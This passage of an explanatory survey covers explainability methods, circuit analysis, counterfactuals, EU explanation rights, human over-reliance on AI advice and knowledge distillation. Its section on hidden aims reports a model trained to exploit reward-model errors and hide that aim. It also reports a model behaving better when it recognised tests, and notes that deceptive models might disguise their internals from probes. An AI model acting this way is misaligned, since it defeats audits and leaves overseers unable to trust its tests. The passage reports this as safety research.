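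The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't prove that SHAP misleads people about most real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

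These results are a serious problem for some common ways of reading attributions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. But the theorem does not apply to every question. The gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, and the farmer can run the model with 11 centimetres of rain to see what it predicts.

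Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs this direct approach needs. Suppose that a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and that L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With n random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and is about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. Running that many trials is feasible for many networks, but testing all the pixels in a photograph together is not. A user who can state the question this precisely may not need an attribution.

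*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each network, stable across equally accurate networks, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change from one to the other.

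### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Claims about circuits are more specific than heat maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the tests single out one circuit, using networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. A network could compute this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms give the same answers but have different intermediate steps.

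The researchers ran each circuit by itself and found 85 that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

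Tiny networks with one easy task may have an unusual amount of spare capacity, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the John and Mary task. Their software found one circuit, then searched for another while penalising any reuse of connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each did the task with 100% accuracy when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about as many as expected by chance.

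Removing the smaller circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, which researchers would normally take as evidence that the model depends on it. Yet 1,193 of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The 96 shared connections may be crucial, or the rest of the model may interfere. A circuit's success in isolation therefore does not reliably show what it does inside the full model. Setting thousands of connections to zero also puts the network in an unnatural state, much as deleting pixels does.

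Circuits that look different may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed but generally worked on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the search for circuits rather than from the model.

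*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices instead of the tokens and reached a less reassuring result. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but their functions were almost uncorrelated. This result and the earlier one may both be right, since the studies varied different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) had suggested that a stable core might exist beneath the unstable connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

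They also recommend a stricter test that keeps only the connections the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with the stricter test.

Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters a good deal to someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network uses. Passing the usual tests shows only that a circuit is one sufficient way to produce the behaviour, so researchers need further evidence to call it the mechanism.

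### Why the criteria disagree

Tests of attributions also differ in which explanation they rate best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reconstructed eight criteria and found that they differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as a good result, and how they combine results into one number.

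Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the fall in output when only that feature is removed.

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall if only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Fall if the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
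|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one criterion, which is possible because the features interact. Removing the first feature lowers the output more than removing any other single feature, but the first two features without the others produce an output of only 1.

Criteria can disagree even when they compare the same inputs. Halving all the scores in the first explanation gives 6, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which raises the infidelity from 0 to about 9.9. If the criterion were instead the correlation between the scores and the falls in output, the result would still be a perfect 1. The halved scores still show which feature matters most, but not how far the output would fall.

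Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria all define faithfulness broadly as accuracy about the model's behaviour, but test different readings of an explanation. A list of two features, for example, could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The criterion should therefore depend on what the explanation is for. This seems right, although their analysis covers only tests that alter the input, and so leaves out retraining.

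US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

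## What are explanations used for, and do they help?

People can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the correct answers, without needing an explanation. Lipton infers that people ask for explanations when accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about. For example, one model predicted which pneumonia patients would die and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have given them less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

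People need different information about a model beyond its accuracy. An engineer wants to know whether it will fail outside the test data, while a rejected loan applicant wants grounds to challenge the decision. A doctor advised by an AI needs to know when to overrule it, and a safety team wants to know whether a model has hidden objectives or behavior. An explanation that helps one of these people may be useless to another, even if it is faithful to the network.

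### Finding faults

In the best-known success, explanations revealed that a classifier was recognising horses by a caption. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses. The researchers computed heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's map highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source.

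Editing the pictures confirmed this. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the older model's prediction but hardly affected the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse". Ordinary testing had not exposed the fault because the test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures.

The neural network's own fault was harder to find than the one in this case, which people often retell as a story about neural networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the network's heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. They then used software to group similar heat maps, and one group of aeroplane pictures stood out. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. The network had learned to use the padding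 as a clue. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

These cases show that heat maps can expose a fault, but not how often they do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

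When the researchers already knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. But the maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore have told an engineer little about whether the model used it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed a reliance on background blur, which has no obvious shape to highlight. Some real faults also lack an obvious shape, such as a hip-fracture model's reliance on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

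Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
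|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already suspect the cue. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the flawed model one point below the sound one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a company from releasing the model.

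It is not settled whether explanation methods can detect unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of comparing these methods and suggests, more hopefully, that some of them may. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to make such comparisons.

The padding case suggests one reason why results differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unsuspected cue because many of their images contained it and their software compared all the heat maps at once. Part of the test by Adebayo and colleagues imitated an engineer who has only images without the tag, so no heat map could highlight it. An engineer looking for unknown faults should therefore probably examine many explanations together, on images from as many sources as possible, and then edit the images to check any suspicion.

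### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant needs different things from an explanation than an engineer does. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that the applicant needs to understand the decision, contest it, and find out what would lead to a better result next time. They propose explanations that state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, ideally the smallest such difference. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

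To find a counterfactual, software keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a new input x′ that is close to the applicant's actual data x but gives the desired output y′:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises any gap between the model's output and the desired one, and d measures how far the new input is from the real one. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

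d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people. A large change in a feature that varies a lot can therefore count as a small distance.

Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the applicant's debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender approves scores of 25 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 10. They could reach 25 with an income of £45,000 or with debts of £2,500. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt, dividing each change by the corresponding deviation gives distances of 15/10 = 1.5 and 7.5/3 = 2.5, so the closest counterfactual is the higher income.

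The absolute values in the formula tend to produce explanations that change only a few features. If the distance used squares instead, the closest solution in this example would raise income by about £11,000 and cut debt by about £2,000. That is harder to remember, and with 20 features the applicant might get 20 small changes.

One clear advantage of a counterfactual over a surrogate model is that it is computed on the model that made the decision. For the bank whose network decided loans by postcode, a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs could show low income as the reason for a rejection. But changing income alone would not alter the network's decision, so a correct counterfactual would have to include a change of postcode, which would give the applicant grounds for complaint.

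In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) give a further reason to prefer counterfactuals for people without technical training. They compare simplified models to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers who know its limits. Someone who doesn't know the limits of a local approximation may mistake it for a description of the whole model. Research in philosophy and psychology also suggests that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which a counterfactual explains directly.

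However, the search can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race (coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black). They then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, the answers included a race of 0.3. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the answers still included an earlier grade average of −1.6. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range.

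The sensible counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected the network's output, but those for white students left race unchanged, even though the network was the same. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore no evidence of fairness. Wachter and colleagues think that statistics on many decisions are a better way to find systematic bias.

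Images are a harder case because the smallest change that makes a network relabel a photograph is often too faint for a person to see. A patient would learn nothing from two scans that look identical but have different diagnoses. Researchers call these faint changes adversarial perturbations and use much the same mathematics to find them.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail. It may depend on something the applicant can't change, such as their age, which is why Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals. It describes the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time the applicant earns £45,000. Some changes also improve the score without making repayment more likely. In Lipton's example, an applicant improves their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. This gives lenders a reason to keep such explanations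 vague.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since found such a right, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

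An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already disclosed enough. A second Austrian court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had given her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could check the calculation. That court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

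On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR's entitlement to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions is a genuine right to an explanation. Its main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. A company also can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

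The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This explanation is very close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the court let the Austrian judges decide whether it would be sufficient in this case.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

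Some post-hoc methods may not meet the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". A surrogate with 96% fidelity usually gives the same answer as the lender's model, but it describes a procedure that the lender did not apply. The court did not discuss surrogates, but an applicant could reasonably argue that an explanation taken from one does not meet the requirement. A counterfactual tested on the lender's own model seems safer, although it explains little of the procedure as a whole.

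The right in the GDPR mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, if these have legal or similarly significant effects, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The person affected can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system has to answer, so a bank can't refer a rejected applicant to its software supplier.

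Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Most rules on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to start on the same day, but lawmakers postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the think tank FPF, gives their new start date as 2 December 2027. The delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in the ninth. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates.

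The right may have little effect before December 2027, though. It applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts operators of systems in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the text would let a private bank start using a credit-scoring system in 2026, leave it largely unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A court might read the Act differently, and applicants can still rely on the GDPR when no person was involved in the decision.

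These rights are too new for anyone to know whether they help people overturn bad decisions. They may also be slow to enforce. In the Austrian case, the customer won in October 2019, but more than five years later judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her.

### Making decisions with AI advice

When a person makes the final decision, an explanation should help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 scans, and a doctor must choose between "tumour" and "no tumour" for each. If the doctor accepts 90% of the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice, they are right in 72 + 10 = 82 cases. Now suppose the system adds persuasive explanations, and the doctor accepts 95% of the correct advice and 80% of the incorrect advice. They are then right in 76 + 4 = 80 cases. The doctor trusts the system more and makes more mistakes,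 a problem known as over-reliance.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they don't show how people work with current models.

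Participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. A likely reason is that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right.

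Even faithful explanations can have this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some participants could see the model's weights, which are a completely accurate account of it, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights were better at predicting the model's output when it used few features. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

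Simpler help may work as well as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and others in which heat maps were no more useful to people than similar images from the training data. Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking them to decide for themselves first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The approach reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses explanations by customer satisfaction could easily choose less effective ones.

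### Looking for hidden aims

Finding faults is harder for safety teams, because a language model might behave well in tests and pursue a different aim later. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could discover such an aim, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the known errors of a reward model, the system that scores responses during training. For example, if the model had learned that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate where nobody wanted it. They also trained it not to disclose this aim.

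Separate teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The exercise therefore shows that access matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability helps. In addition, the researchers had planted the aim, and the teams knew there was something to find.

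Examining a model's internals can also help when the model recognises that it is being tested. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, researchers suppressed representations connected with artificial or suspicious scenarios. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the tests, which its answers alone would not have revealed. Suppressing the representations may also have had other effects, as with any intervention of this kind.

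In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditors another tool, verbal descriptions of activations. AI agents could use these descriptions to identify a hidden aim of the same type as in the 2025 exercise without the training data, which removes one objection to that exercise. Auditors still have to confirm each finding in some other way.

Researchers disagree about how much reassurance such tools can offer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that researchers should aim to examine models much as doctors examine patients with brain scans, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. A few weeks later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, challenged this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda's main point is that finding no sign of deception does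 not show that there is none. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and a deceptive plan could be in that part. Researchers also have no confirmed cases of naturally deceptive models to test their tools on, and a very capable model might learn to disguise its internals.

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a probe detects 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, the probe will catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a single alarm would not justify shutting down a model.

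Nanda still sees value in the work, because tests of behaviour also have serious weaknesses, especially if models can recognise them, and two imperfect methods that fail for different reasons are safer than one. In the example above, the probe reduces the conversations that need a closer look from a million to about 10,000, which saves a lot of work if a second method can check them. The results so far fit this more modest case for internals. In the published audits, studying internals has mostly produced leads, which auditors then confirmed with experiments or by searching the training data. Internals are therefore useful for finding problems, but a developer who finds nothing in a model's activations still has little basis for declaring the model honest.

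## What does a student network take over from its teacher?

An audit of a model applies to a smaller copy only if the copy works in the same way. Distillation doesn't guarantee this, because the student only has to match its teacher's outputs. Researchers have therefore compared the outputs, heat maps and internal circuits of students and their teachers. Students often copy less than their size would allow, but they can also learn things that their training data doesn't appear to contain.

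### A digit the student had never seen

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits with a teacher that made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, the student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3. It therefore recognised 87% of the 3s without having seen one in training.

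Most of the remaining errors came from the student's bias for 3, which was much too low because 3 had never been the right answer in its training. When the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student made only 109 errors and recognised 98.6% of the 3s. They chose 3.5 to suit the test images, which slightly inflates the result, but the student had clearly learned what a 3 looks like.

A student network can learn about a digit from the teacher's outputs for images of other digits. Suppose the teacher gives one image of a 2 a 10⁻⁶ probability of being a 3, and another a 10⁻⁹ probability. At a temperature of 20, the probability of 3 rises to about 0.50 times that of 2 for the first image and 0.35 times for the second, so the student can learn which 2s look more like 3s. Even a student trained only on 7s and 8s learned something about the other digits. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong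 at first, but only 13.2% after the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8.

### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often a student and its teacher gave the same top answer. In many of their tests the two had the same architecture, so the student could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. A small student network trained on handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. But for ResNet-56, a larger network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even with the most training data they tried.

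Some of this agreement doesn't come from copying. If one model classifies 95% of images correctly and another 75%, they must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Stanton and colleagues found that, in many cases, a teacher's own students agreed with it only slightly more often than students of a separately trained teacher did. A surrogate model's fidelity score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often a model that wasn't trained to imitate the original would agree with it.

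A student with the same architecture as its teacher can also be more accurate than the teacher, but only if it doesn't copy the teacher perfectly. In the ResNet-56 tests, extra training data made the student match its teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. But when *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) included smaller datasets, it found that students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation, though none reached 100% agreement.

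Larger students, other architectures and more varied images made little difference to the match. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main problem was optimisation, because students disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. With a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then tried starting the student at a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

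θ_student = λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_random

Training settled on a poor match when λ was 0.25 or less, but agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100% when λ was 0.375 or more. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights left agreement on test images unchanged at about 77%.

### Concepts and heat maps

An imperfect copy might still be easier to interpret than a network trained without a teacher. Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, counted concept detectors, which are like probes made of a single unit. For each unit, they marked the parts of an image where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the area that people had labelled as, for example, a dog. The unit counted as a detector if

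(area in both) / (area in either) > 0.05

A ResNet-18 network trained on ordinary labels had 275 detectors in its last convolutional layer, and one distilled from a teacher had 312. A third, trained with label smoothing, had only 219. Label smoothing also softens the labels, but it does so by spreading some probability evenly over all classes, so soft targets alone don't explain the increase. The researchers attribute the increase to the teacher's information about which classes are similar, which may help a student learn what different breeds of dog have in common.

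However, the count doesn't show that the detectors came from the teacher. A student distilled from another ResNet-18 had 316 detectors, which is more than its teacher had if that teacher had about 275, like the other networks of that type. The explanation about dogs also fits only part of the increase from 275 to 312, because detectors for objects rose from 146 to 155, while those for whole scenes rose from 41 to 74.

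Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled ResNet-152 into ResNet-34, a network about a third of its size, and measured how much of each heat map fell on the labelled object. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights a broad region, and Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail. In their two best settings, the share of the Grad-CAM map on the object was 4–6% higher than for a ResNet-34 trained without a teacher. The Guided Grad-CAM share was lower in all five settings, by roughly 8% or more. They conclude that a student takes over the region its teacher attends to more readily than the fine structure within it.

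This evidence for inheritance is weak because the study compared the students' maps with object outlines, not with the teacher's maps. All four scores fell when the teacher's outputs made up 90% of the loss, though one would expect them to rise if the teacher were the source of the improvement. In a separate experiment, ResNet-34 scored nearly the same with each of three teachers, so its own architecture may matter more than the teacher. The result for fine detail is also doubtful because it relies on Guided Grad-CAM maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had found barely change when a network's weights are randomised.

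### Which circuits survive

Circuits allow a more direct comparison of teacher and student. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examined GPT-2 small and its student DistilGPT-2, which has six layers instead of twelve. One task used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The student was right 87.3% of the time and the teacher 94.0%. An attention head in the teacher's layer 9 that compares the years had a close counterpart in the student's layer 4, and their attention patterns correlated at 0.945.

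On the John and Mary task, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%. This is worse than guessing between the two names, so the student tended to choose the repeated name. None of its heads performed the function of the teacher's name movers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's fewer layers. This is plausible, but they tested only two circuits in one pair of models.

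In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how the same two models continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. They found three heads with counterparts in the student and removed each one to measure how much the model's preference for the correct number fell.

| Role of the head | Position in GPT-2 | Position in DistilGPT-2 | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
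| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the final token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The student depends much more on each head, probably because it has fewer backups. It has also lost another of the teacher's heads and merged the work of two MLP layers into one. Haskins and Adams found a similar dependence on fewer components in students of BERT and of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A student can therefore be more fragile than its teacher even when it gives the same answers.

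Each head in the table has the same number within its layer in both models, which would happen by chance only once in 1,728 times. The student probably received these heads as weights and then adjusted them, rather than learning them from the teacher's outputs alone. Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention that DistilGPT-2 started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. The two studies are therefore good evidence of what survives when a developer removes half of a network's layers and retrains the rest, but weaker evidence of what a student with random starting weights would learn.

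Developers can also train a student to use its teacher's circuit. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, paired heads that had similar effects on a task and added a penalty for differences between them:

L = L_answers + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

Circuit distillation compares pairs of heads using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two heads agree on which inputs are similar, and takes a sum over the pairs. On a task that required keeping track of which box contained which object, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored 72% before training, 78% after ordinary distillation and 82% after circuit distillation. Its teacher scored 85%. When the heads were paired at random, the student's score fell to 63%.

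The researchers also tested the circuit with the student's other heads disabled. It scored 70% before training, 71% after ordinary distillation and 79% after circuit distillation. Ordinary distillation had therefore improved the student's answers while barely improving the circuit. But circuit distillation requires the teacher's weights and a circuit that researchers have already found.

### Subliminal learning

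In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student can acquire a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic design, which often uses lists of numbers:

1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as "998, 799, 388".
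3. Train the student on these lists. It is usually the same model as the teacher, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated this with a million number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A student that started as the same model named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student that started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The study trained one student per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two starting models is very large.

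Cloud and others also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting model matters. It is easiest to follow for a single small training step, the case with which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) begins. Let δ be the small change in the weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J contain the rates at which the outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. With a squared-error loss and a step size of η, the student's first step is Δ = ηJᵀJδ, which means that

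Δ · δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its output for numbers is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for cats is w₂. The teacher's w₂ is 1 higher than the student's, so its number output is also 1 higher. Gradient descent matches this output by raising both of the student's weights by 0.5, which increases the student's preference for cats even though the word never appeared in its training data. If a different student's number output were w₁ − w₂, raising that output by 1 would increase w₁ by 0.5 and lower w₂ by 0.5, so its preference for cats would fall.

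The theorem assumes small steps and guarantees only the overall direction, so it doesn't ensure that any particular trait will pass to the student. It need not conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that shared initial weights did not improve the match, because their teachers had trained for a long time from those weights. In subliminal learning, the teacher differs from the shared starting point, a fully trained model, only by a prompt or some further training. This is more like starting a student close to the teacher's final weights, which did produce nearly perfect agreement.

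The trait seems to pass through a few specific token choices. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that leaving these positions out of training mostly prevents it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses also destroys the signal.

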